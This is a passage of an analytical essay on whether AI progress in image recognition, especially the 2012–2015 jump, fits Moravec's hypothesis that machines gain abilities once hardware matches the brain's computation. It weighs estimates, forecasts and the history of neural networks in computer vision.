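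The closest equivalent to evolution in machine learning is the research that comes before the final training run, including failed designs and automated searches, so it should count separately from training compute. Researchers also reused some of evolution's work when Fukushima copied the layout of the neocognitron from studies of cats and monkeys. But AlexNet started from random weights, so its training also had to produce edge detectors that animals largely develop under genetic guidance.

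Moravec saw that a robot, unlike an animal, can receive a copy of what another machine has learned. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside robots, to process the training examples and pass on the results.

ResNet-152, from the 2015 contest, shows how well that ratio works. Classifying one image takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP, and training the network took about 10¹⁹. A robot that classified ten images per second would need 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and at that speed the robot would take about three years to train the network. A factory computer 1,000 times faster would take about 28 hours.

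The hardware hypothesis therefore needs two thresholds, one for running a perception system and one for training it. Moravec's estimates of 1,000 MIPS for the retina and 100 million MIPS for the brain both apply to running the system. A computer that reaches them could still be far too slow to train the network it can run.

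## Whether the timing of the jump fits the hardware hypothesis

Image recognition improved sharply between 2012 and 2015. According to the threshold claim, machines reach human-level skill at a task at about the time affordable hardware matches the computing power of the nervous tissue that does it. The jump therefore fits the claim only if affordable hardware first matched the human visual system at about that time.

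### A graphics card and the visual system

Each of AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards sold for about $500 from late 2010 and could do at most 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Estimates for the human visual cortex run from about 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the table uses three values within that range. Of these whole-brain figures, the low value is 1% of Moravec's, the middle value is 10% of Carlsmith's best guess, and the high value is 10% of the top of Carlsmith's range. The last column assumes that the speed available for $500 doubles every two years.

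| Estimate for the visual system | FLOP per second | Speed of one GTX 580, as a share | Year a $500 card matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹² | 158% | 2009 |
| Middle | 10¹⁴ | 1.6% | 2022 |
| High | 10¹⁶ | 0.016% | 2036 |

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. That is about 13.3 doublings, or roughly 27 years at two years per doubling. A jump in any year from 2009 to 2036 would have matched an estimate in the range, so the fact that it came in 2012 is only weak evidence for the hardware hypothesis.

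The definition of "affordable" can vary just as much. A $5 million supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as a $500 card, so switching the standard from one to the other can move the date by another 27 years.

A fairer test uses an estimate published before the jump. In 1998, Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. If vision takes 1 to 10% of that, a $500 graphics card would have reached the required speed between 2009 and 2016, and the jump falls inside that window. But his 1988 estimate was 10¹³, which gives a window from 2003 to 2009, too early for AlexNet. Also, the 1 to 10% share comes from Carlsmith in 2020, after the jump.

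The comparison changes if one counts the computation the networks used instead of the card's top speed. At ten images per second, about as fast as people can recognise them, AlexNet needs 1.45 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. That is about 1% of the card's top speed, 1.5% of the low estimate and 0.015% of the middle one. ResNet-152, which in 2015 made fewer errors than the human annotator, needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per second, a tenth of the low estimate and a thousandth of the middle one.

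At face value, this counts against the threshold claim, because machines reached human scores with much less computation than the tissue seems to perform. A defender can reply that the visual cortex does far more than name objects. If naming takes 1% of its capacity, as Carlsmith assumed, the three estimates fall to 10¹⁰, 10¹² and 10¹⁴, and ResNet-152's computation lies between the low and middle ones. But this result depends on the 1% figure, which Carlsmith described as made up.

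Hardware that could run AlexNet also arrived too early to explain the timing of the jump. A good desktop processor from about 2005 could perform roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at its peak, enough to process a few images per second. Training the network would still have been expensive in 2005, but training compute doesn't fit the hardware hypothesis any better. A child's visual cortex performs perhaps 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP by the age of six, at least 100 times more than the roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP needed to train ResNet-152.

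### Moravec's forecasts and what happened

Moravec revised his forecasts several times, and most of them predicted when a machine of a given price would reach a given speed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how the numbers changed. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons. Ten years later he scaled up by volume instead.

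| Forecast made | Operations per second for the brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10¹² | a million or more linked microprocessors, for billions of dollars | ten years after a crash programme began |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 personal computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Nobody paid for the crash programme. The 1988 book also predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. This had happened by 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second.

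Moravec's forecast for home computers depended heavily on the pace of improvement. In the data he published in 1998, the best value for 1997 was 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same money would take an 840,000-fold improvement, or almost 20 doublings. He thought that computer performance was by then doubling every 12 months. At that rate, computers would reach the target in about 2017. They would reach it in 2027 if performance doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years.

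Graphics cards have improved roughly on Moravec's schedule. In 2017 Nvidia sold a gaming card with a peak of 10¹³ FLOP per second for $700, and in January 2025 it sold one with a peak of 10¹⁴ for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. But Moravec measured speed with ordinary benchmarks on general-purpose computers. By that measure, a good home processor today runs at roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of his target, and would take another 13 years to reach it at one doubling every two years. So the 1998 forecast came true about five years early if graphics cards count, and otherwise looks likely to fail.

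These dates are for hardware, and Moravec did not always expect ability to arrive at the same time. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach the speed of a brain before 2030, but Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, expected humanlike competence in such machines only after forty years, or about 2038.

His forecasts about robots are a better test of the threshold claim, because they concern what machines can do. He hoped for factory vehicles that could work in unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum robots by 2005, and multipurpose robots with a lizard's sense of space by 2010. He based this schedule on matching the brains of lizards, mice, monkeys and people to the expected growth of computing power. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the early ones navigated mostly by bumping into furniture. Multipurpose household robots had not arrived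 by 2010, or for years afterwards. He had already admitted in 1998 that the household robots he expected in *Mind Children* had failed to appear, and guessed that his new schedule was "too bold in the short run". The computing power he predicted arrived roughly on time but the robots were late, which is a problem for the theory that enough computing power brings capable robots.

### The order in which machines mastered tasks

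Estimates of the visual system's computing power are too vague to test the date the hypothesis predicts, so the order in which machines mastered different tasks may be more useful. If machines master a task when their computing power matches that of the brain tissue responsible for it, they should master tasks that use little of the brain before those that use a lot.

Hearing occupies much less of the human cortex than sight. If the threshold claim is right and the difference is tenfold, speech recognition should have reached human level about three doublings of computing power, or some seven years, before image recognition. Deep networks improved speech recognition a year before they improved image recognition, but human-level scores came in 2015 for photographs and only in 2016 or 2017 for telephone calls. These dates don't support the threshold claim, though the comparison is imperfect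 because transcribing a call takes knowledge of language as well as hearing.

Reading handwritten digits is another awkward case for the hardware hypothesis. People read digits and recognise foxes with much the same visual system, yet machines had an error rate below 1% on digits in 1998, 14 years before AlexNet. Digits are an easier problem and need less computation. If a lack of computation held perception back, machines should have learned to read digits earlier, whether or not brains are a useful guide to how much computation a task needs.

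Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computing power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought people are best at what mattered to their ancestors' survival, so machines would match those abilities last.

Much of this has held up. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2026 AI systems were helping to prove major theorems while household robots were still clumsy with everyday objects. He had put social interaction among the peaks, but machines could converse fluently well before they could handle objects skillfully. His ordering of tasks is the most impressive part of his record, but it ranks them only by their importance in evolution. It doesn't measure how much brain tissue each task uses, so it can't show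 that machines succeed at a task because their computation matches the brain's.

### Comparing machines with bees

Small animals allow a closer comparison, because machines passed the computing power of their brains long ago. According to James Marshall, who studies bee brains, a bee has about a million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person, yet it navigates, avoids collisions and does much else that engineers want from drones (Fortune, 2022).

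At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, a bee's brain is equivalent to a 1,000 MIPS computer, a speed home computers reached by about 2000. Scaling Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain by number of neurons gives about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for a bee, the speed of a 2005 desktop processor. According to the threshold claim, machines should have begun to fly and navigate like bees around then. Two decades later, engineers still regarded bees as a model to learn from. Part of the reason is that a drone has to carry its computer and battery. A simulated drone doesn't, yet nobody had written a desktop program with a bee's whole range of skills.

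*How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares bees with neural networks on a narrower task and gets the opposite result. The task is few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees only a few examples of each category. By an estimate that relies on many approximations, the networks could match the bees with about 1,000 times less computation. If that ratio applied everywhere, machines would perform as well as animals about ten doublings, or 20 years, before their hardware matched the computing power of animal brains.

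One critic of the comparison pointed out that a bee's visual system can distinguish many kinds of things, and that probably only a small part of it works on the task in the experiment. The network, by contrast, does only that task. A bee that needed only this skill would presumably have evolved a much smaller brain. The comparison of ResNet-152 with the human visual cortex has the same problem, and researchers can't correct for it without knowing which neurons do what.

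Bees may also solve the problem in a way that needs less computation. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a model in which a bee's own movements in flight produce signals that make patterns easier to recognise. A network that receives a single still photograph can't use movement in this way. A bee therefore uses more computation than a machine for one task and less for another, so no single conversion rate between neurons and FLOP fits both.

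### Do networks come to resemble the visual cortex?

Researchers have also examined the networks' inner layers. If networks succeed because they approach what the brain does, these layers should respond to images much as visual neurons do, and the resemblance should grow with scale.

Two studies from 2014 suggested that this was happening. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They found that networks that were better at naming objects tended to predict the neurons' responses better, even though nobody had trained them to. Their best network explained about half of the variation that any model could explain. Charles Cadieu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had a simple classifier sort pictures of objects using either the recorded neural activity or the output of a network's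 upper layers. The classifier did as well with the best networks of the time as it did with the neurons.

Later work has not confirmed a steady convergence. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate ImageNet networks had become worse than some less accurate ones at predicting neural activity in this area. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. With larger networks and more training images, the networks' behaviour, including their mistakes, kept getting closer to that of people and monkeys, but their resemblance to neural activity levelled off.

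In 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, found a more favourable pattern when they trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. The networks resembled the brain more when they were bigger, trained for longer, or trained on photographs of the kind people normally see. The human recordings average over many neurons, while the monkey studies measured a few neurons directly, so the results need not conflict.

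The networks of 2013 already resembled the cortex fairly well, while doing a hundredth or less of its computation by most estimates. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the resemblance depends on matching the cortex's computation. Networks and brains more likely developed similar solutions because they had similar problems to solve.

### Vast computers that miscount coffee mugs

AI systems in 2026 are trained with far more computation than a child's visual cortex performs. Training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 50,000 times the estimate for a six-year-old. If matching the cortex's computation were enough, such systems should see at least as well as a child.

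*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each model tried every question several times.

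The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, so the mistakes probably occur in perception rather than in reasoning.

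Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because at least one model in a test panel had got them wrong. The 73% figure therefore describes errors on known weaknesses, and it also depends on how many questions involve pictures. It doesn't show that models fail at most visual tasks. A single-try score of 96% or more would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier.

Models score much lower on a harder test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had answered correctly without help. Each model had three tries at a question, which counted as solved if any of its answers was right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences between things but only 27.5% of those about counting, and no other model counted better. Su and colleagues had removed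 questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores exaggerate the models' weakness.

A supporter of the threshold claim can answer that much of the computation in these systems goes into text. In many published designs, a comparatively small network turns the picture into a few hundred or a few thousand lists of numbers, and the large language model works only with those. The part that processes the picture may therefore still fall short of the visual cortex in computing power. This reply is reasonable, but in 2015 a much smaller network was enough to match a person at naming photographs. A supporter who now says that seeing needs far more computing power has to treat that result as success at one narrow task, and can no longer use the human-level scores of 2015 as evidence for the threshold claim.

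### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected brain comparisons altogether in a 2021 essay written partly as a conversation with an imaginary Moravec. The essay is about general intelligence, but most of its argument also applies to perception.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a machine to think once engineers can supply it with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that predicting machine intelligence from computing power sounds more sensible only because people know less about computation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, so when a person recognises something in half a second, the brain can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. It makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can take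 billions of steps in sequence, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the other way round. Some jobs that take a brain a lot of computation should therefore take a chip very little.

He also objected that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware a task needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the available hardware. As knowledge grows, a task needs less hardware, and machines gain the ability once the available hardware is enough, which could happen well above or well below the power of a brain. The requirement can fall quickly. On ImageNet, better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 in seven years.

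In the part of the conversation set in 1988, Yudkowsky added that if matching hardware were nearly enough, the supercomputers of the time should have been better at reproducing spiders' vision and agility.

Carl Shulman defended Moravec in the discussion that followed. He argued that computing power had grown by many factors of ten while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so forecasts should give hardware the most weight without ignoring other factors. He conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule and that Moravec had not foreseen that the price of computing would fall more slowly. But he argued that the AI boom had come from methods that need enormous computation, and had come when machines had roughly the amount of computing power Moravec had indicated.

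Others in the discussion thought that Yudkowsky's essay had misrepresented Moravec. The essay says he predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when the best supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. The passage in *Mind Children* dates the supercomputer to 2010 and a personal computer of the same speed to 2030. One participant took Moravec to mean that serious research could begin only once such computers were cheap, so success would come some time later.

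Shulman relies on comparisons with brains more loosely than Moravec does. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he uses them to rule out extremes. He would be surprised if a tiny fraction of an insect's computation were enough for general intelligence, or if engineers needed as much computation as the whole of evolution. Between those extremes, he would spread his expectations fairly evenly over the factors of ten. He mentions calculators as an exception. They do arithmetic with a minute fraction of a brain's computation, because arithmetic needs reliable serial steps.

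The evidence on perception supports Yudkowsky's view about dates. Machines matched people at naming photographs with perhaps a thousandth of the computation in the middle estimate, and they fly worse than bees despite using far more computation than a bee has. Shulman's looser version still holds, since nobody has found a way to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs on the 1-MIPS computers of the 1980s, and it would be surprising if anyone did. The threshold claim is therefore a rough guide to which machines are far too slow, but it can't show whether the jump should have come in 2002, 2012 or 2022.

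### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), kept most of the hardware hypothesis but left out the brain. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. The two methods he had in mind were search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning.

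Sutton saw the same sequence in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later it limits the program, and progress comes from a simpler method that uses far more computation. In vision, researchers searched for edges, then simple solid shapes, then SIFT features, until deep networks replaced all of these. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had found the losing approach most interesting.

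The essay explains why the feature-based programs of 2011 lost to AlexNet without any estimate of what a brain does. It also predicts that methods with fewer assumptions will gain as computing gets cheaper, and the later success of vision transformers broadly fits that prediction. But its lesson is only about which methods win "in the end", so it would have been equally true if the jump had come in 2005 or 2025. The essay also separates knowledge from computation too sharply. Convolution is an assumption about images that researchers built in, and AlexNet could hardly have learned from a million photographs without it.

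### Did cheap hardware bring the methods with it?

The discovery claim, that researchers find good methods within years once experiments are affordable, also doesn't depend on comparing computers with brains. Moravec supported it by pointing out that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI researchers worked throughout with about 1 MIPS. They moved from machines that cost millions of dollars to minicomputers and then to personal workstations, so progress in hardware gave them cheaper computers rather than faster ones. After 1990 their computers could hardly get any cheaper, so their speed rose instead, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles, and Moravec wrote that approaches long ago dismissed as fruitless were suddenly working.

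Robin Hanson replied that AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computer speed. Other researchers, he said, had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec had no evidence that faster machines would help with those. This is a good objection to a theory of all AI, but it doesn't weaken the claim about perception, where both men agreed that speed mattered.

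Supercomputers are a harder problem for the discovery claim. The fastest machines of 1998 could do about a trillion calculations per second. Running at a third of that speed, one could have trained AlexNet in 16 days, if a million labelled photographs had existed. Virginia Tech's cluster of 2004 could have done it in under two days. So hardware fast enough to train AlexNet existed 8 to 14 years before AlexNet did.

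According to Moravec, researchers did not use such machines because only a handful existed, and most belonged to laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes. Cheaper parallel machines were disappointing. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot vision program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, at a time when his desktop computer already delivered 20.

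Cost matters even more when researchers don't yet know what will work, because most of their experiments will fail. If a machine lasts four years, one AlexNet training run would have used up about $7,000 of the 2004 cluster's price, and a hundred runs about $700,000. A run on two GTX 580 cards used up about $4 of their price. With those cards, a graduate student could try an idea without asking anyone for money, even if most of the field considered it hopeless.

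Moravec made a similar point with a simple model. He imagined 1,000 researchers whose computers become twice as fast every year and reach the required speed in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of the researchers would pay for machines eight times as fast and bring the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, would bring it forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked the most important number, the number of trials needed to succeed.

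Progress was quick after GPUs became easy to program in 2007. Researchers were using them to train large networks by 2009 and set records in digit recognition in 2010. Rectified units, better starting weights and dropout came into use by 2012, and batch normalisation and residual connections by 2015. Moravec had expected other methods to beat neural networks in robots, so he foresaw the effect of cheap hardware but not which method would benefit.

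The digit readers of 1989 are the best evidence against the discovery claim. Dropout and slightly shifted training images would have removed many of their errors with days of computing on the workstation already in use, yet dropout took another 23 years to appear. Having experiments within a university group's reach therefore doesn't guarantee discovery, and the claim works best for methods whose benefits show only in large networks. When limited to those methods and to experiments a university group could run, the discovery claim fits the record better than the threshold claim does.

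A jump in about 2012 would also be expected if cheap chips had acted mainly by supplying data. The same fall in the price of electronics that produced fast GPUs also produced digital cameras, cheap storage and a web full of photographs, and without these there would have been no ImageNet. For photographs, timing alone can't show whether data or computing power mattered more, because the images and the programmable GPUs arrived within three years of each other. Speech recognition allows the two to be separated, because the Switchboard recordings were already two decades old when deep networks transformed the results in 2011.

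## Who expected the jump and why most researchers did not

By 2011 deep networks had transformed speech recognition, and a university group could buy the graphics cards and download the photographs it needed to do the same for images. Yet hardly anyone in computer vision expected a neural network to win the 2012 ImageNet contest. Most accounts of what researchers believed come from people who already knew the result, so statements from before 2012 are better evidence.

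### What vision researchers thought of neural networks

Statements from the time confirm that neural networks were out of fashion. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. That remark was in print by 2003. The 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, explained neural networks but recommended trying an SVM first on an unfamiliar problem.

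Some researchers were hostile as well as doubtful. In the 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's designers recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In a letter to the organisers in early 2012, which circulated online, LeCun wrote that the paper beat all published results on three standard tests of labelling the parts of a scene, and that the reviewers had counted it as a weakness that the program learned its own features. According to the letter, the conference did not reject the paper; LeCun withdrew it after reading the reviews.

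The rest of the evidence comes from people's recollections. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2017 that most of his field, himself included, had doubted that networks could compete with hand-designed features. He remembers telling Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the photographs they used in their own work. Fei-Fei Li at first did not believe the 2012 result. In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, she writes that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". The Understanding AI writer who quotes her took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008 and came away thinking that networks were a backwater.

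Patrick Winston, who taught MIT's introductory AI course, told his students in 2015 that he and his colleagues had almost dropped neural networks from it in 2010. He said nobody had ever made one that was "worth a darn for doing anything", and that they kept the topic mainly so that students wouldn't waste time reinventing it. He was wrong about the history, because neural networks had been reading bank cheques since the mid-1990s. His mistake shows how little impression that success had made outside its own field, even on a professor of AI.

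These memories agree with evidence from the time, though researchers did not neglect neural networks as completely as the usual story claims. Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, objected to a claim by Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. In 2011 his own group's networks, trained on GPUs, had won a well-publicised contest in recognising traffic signs. They made half as many errors as people and a third as many as the next best program, which LeCun had co-written. A vision researcher could still have discounted this result because each picture showed a single sign, and road authorities design signs to be easy to tell apart.

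Malik attended Krizhevsky's presentation of AlexNet in Florence. He recalls that the audience was impressed, but people asked whether other groups could repeat the result and whether it would extend to finding objects within a scene. Sceptics and believers checked in their own laboratories, and within a year or two most of the field had switched to neural networks. The sceptics had forecast wrongly, but they changed their minds quickly once they had results they could test.

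### What the believers predicted

Nobody seems to have published a forecast that a neural network would beat hand-designed features on photographs in about 2012. The closest was in 2006, when Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov wrote in *Science* about deep networks that compress images and reconstruct them. They said backpropagation would train these networks very well if computers were fast enough, datasets big enough and starting weights good enough, and that all three conditions now held. The conditions did not hold for naming the objects in photographs until 2012.

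Hinton also recognised early what GPUs could do. After his students' success with speech in 2009, he told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Hinton has said that he then asked Nvidia for a free card and the company refused.

LeCun described the weakness of the leading approach before AlexNet exposed it. In slides for a March 2009 talk, LeCun (2009) called learning the features "the next frontier". In a May 2010 talk, LeCun (2010) criticised the standard combination of hand-designed features and a simple classifier, and asked for methods that could learn whole tasks such as vision from end to end. This is close to a description of AlexNet, but he did not say when such methods would succeed or suggest that labelled photographs would be enough.

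He and the other believers put their hopes in unlabelled data instead. One method, sparse coding, takes up much of LeCun (2010), in *Learning Hierarchies of Visual Features*, a set of slides from that July. The program learns a dictionary of small patterns, W, from which it can rebuild any patch of an image, Y, by adding up a few of them. It chooses the amounts of each pattern, Z, to minimise

‖Y − WZ‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|.

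The first term measures how badly the rebuilt patch matches the original. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The program needs no labels, so it can learn from any image.

This was a sensible bet while labels were scarce, but Malik recalls that it brought little success on the tests that mattered in his field. AlexNet won by learning from labels alone, though its designers still expected pretraining to help. The believers were right that programs should learn their own features, but wrong about how the first big success would come. Learning from unlabelled images became important about ten years later, with far more computation.

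Others made much broader forecasts. Schmidhuber wrote in 2007 of an "Omega point" in about 2040, though Armstrong and Sotala (2012) remark in *How We're Predicting AI* that it takes careful reading to find out what would count as one. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that he saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. He relied heavily on the growth of computing power, as Moravec had. These forecasts concern general intelligence, so the jump in image recognition supports them but doesn't test their dates. They also gave vision researchers no reason to choose neural networks over SVMs.

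Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was unusually careful in his forecasts. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition might need a different type of computer that worked in parallel and spread each function over many components. Two years later he wrote that research on simulated neurons had "a long-range future" but would probably bring nothing spectacular within a decade or two. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes both passages.

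Many believers in neural networks had made less careful predictions, and an outsider in 2010 could fairly hold that against them. In 1958 newspapers reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and see. AlexNet's designers admit that in the 1980s backpropagation did not meet its advocates' very high expectations.

In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton showed his students two bets that experts on neural networks made in 1995. Larry Jackel, who worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, bet a dinner that by 2000 people would understand why big networks trained on large datasets work well. He lost, because there was still no such theory by then. His colleague Vladimir Vapnik, who helped to invent the SVM, bet another dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks like those of 1995. He lost too, because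 people were still using them in 2005.

### Why the sceptics' reasons were persuasive

Vision researchers ranked methods mainly by their results on Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC. These datasets had so few images that hand-designed features really did work better than learned ones, which needed more data to overtake them. The rankings were a reasonable way to choose a method for a dataset of that size, but it was a mistake to extend them to a million images, and researchers had some warning. In 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed that a deliberately crude imitation of the first stage of the visual cortex did about as well on Caltech-101 as the best programs, then failed a simpler test in which objects varied in position, size and angle. Caltech-101 was therefore a poor guide to object recognition, though this finding did not show which method would win on a better dataset.

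Theory appeared to favour SVMs too. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a standard result of statistical learning theory guarantees that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + √(h/N).

N is the number of training examples, and h is the method's capacity, the number of examples it could fit however they were labeled. An SVM with a wide margin can have a small h even if it uses thousands of features. A network's h is usually at least about as large as its number of parameters.

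LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters and 60,000 training digits, so the last term is √1, or 100 percentage points. For AlexNet it is √50, or about 700 points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing about either network. Many researchers treated the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. But by 1998 they could see that a network might do well without a guarantee, because LeNet-5's test error was only about 0.6 points above its training error. In the same year, Peter Bartlett published a proof that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. The fear of overfitting was reasonable for small datasets, and even AlexNet needed dropout, but it was a weak argument against large networks in general.

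The worry about local minima was less well founded. SVM training has a single lowest point, so two researchers with the same data and settings get the same result, whereas a network might get stuck at a poor local minimum. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, LeCun said that minima bad enough to trap the training turned out to be rare, and that larger networks got stuck less. He said experiments rather than theorems convinced people of this. Preferring the more predictable method was sensible when both were equally accurate, but nobody had good evidence that bad minima would ruin large networks, and the only way to find out was to train them.

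In 2017 another researcher, Ali Rahimi, compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods had so little theory behind them. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He said the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because researchers preferred methods with good theory. He was defending his own life's work, but the two cases above support him.

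The choice of tests also unintentionally favoured the leading methods. Malik's demand for results on real photographs was fair, since a program that reads digits may be useless for finding a bicycle in a street. But the accepted collections of photographs were too small to train a large network, and vision researchers dismissed MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks did well, as toys. ImageNet was large enough. In 2014 Ross Girshick, Malik and two colleagues trained AlexNet's design on ImageNet, adapted it to PASCAL VOC and beat the previous best score there by more than 30%. The network succeeded on photographs that had favoured hand-designed features because it had done most of its learning on ImageNet.

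Finally, few people still had the experience to offer a different opinion. Bengio told Fortune (2019) that funding for neural networks had been difficult to get until the Canadian government contributed some. As a student, LeCun came across a paper by Hinton that used coded language to avoid the taboo on neural networks. Someone who asked a hundred vision researchers for a forecast in 2010 would have heard mostly from people who had never trained a large network. These researchers had largely learned their opinion from one another, so a hundred of them supplied little more evidence than ten, and their majority view deserved less trust than that of experts usually does. The remaining enthusiasts were not neutral either, because anyone easily discouraged had already left.

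### Branwen's trap and the cheque readers

These errors reinforced one another. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that they formed a trap that researchers could hardly have escaped earlier.

While computers are slow and datasets small, a researcher can always get better results by building in knowledge of the problem, and a general method that has to learn everything does worst. The general method therefore attracts little money and few students, and its lack of results then seems to justify the neglect. The built-in knowledge will later hold the specialised methods back, but nobody can see this yet because neither kind of method can be run at a large scale. Computers keep getting cheaper, but this changes nothing as long as no one takes forecasts about the general method seriously. Eventually a single GPU is enough to try many ideas and set a record,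 and the effect of years of hardware progress appears all at once.

Branwen also describes a catch-22. With the right techniques, a supercomputer could have produced an impressive demonstration years earlier, which would have justified the cost. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and no one would pay to run those on a supercomputer. Branwen thinks that if researchers had known the techniques from the start, machines' abilities would have improved gradually from the 1980s.

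The cheque readers of the 1990s contradict the broadest version of Branwen's claim. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system built around a convolutional network that was reading several million cheques a day. According to an estimate in a later history, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. A general method had therefore succeeded commercially when computers were thousands of times slower than the graphics cards used to train AlexNet. An image of a digit is so small that computing power was not scarce for this task, and the network did not look like the worst choice. Branwen's argument holds better if it applies only to problems too large for the computers of the time.

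Success with cheques also did little to persuade anyone that networks were special. Networks had their best record at reading digits, but SVMs did as well with less expert tuning and had better theory behind them. In the 1998 comparison, LeNet-5 trained with distorted digits and an SVM trained with shifted digits both had an error rate of 0.8%. In 2002 an SVM reached 0.56%. It also did not help that AT&T broke itself up in 1996, which separated the researchers from the engineers who sold the cheque readers.

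Branwen asks which graph he should have believed before 2012, and whether one existed. The sizes of images on which convolutional networks did well would have made a rough one:

| Year | Task | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Handwritten digits (16 × 16 pixels) | 256 |
| 1998 | Handwritten digits (LeNet-5) | 1,024 |
| 2004 | Five kinds of toy, photographed in stereo | 18,432 |
| 2012 | 1,000 categories of photograph (AlexNet) | 150,528 |

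The 2004 result deserved more attention than it got. LeCun's group reported error rates of about 7% for a convolutional network and 13% for an SVM on images of toys that were not in the training data. The SVM worked from raw pixels, so the test did not include the best hand-designed features. Three data points before 2012 were too few to predict when networks would work well on photographs, but they showed that the range of tasks networks could handle was growing.

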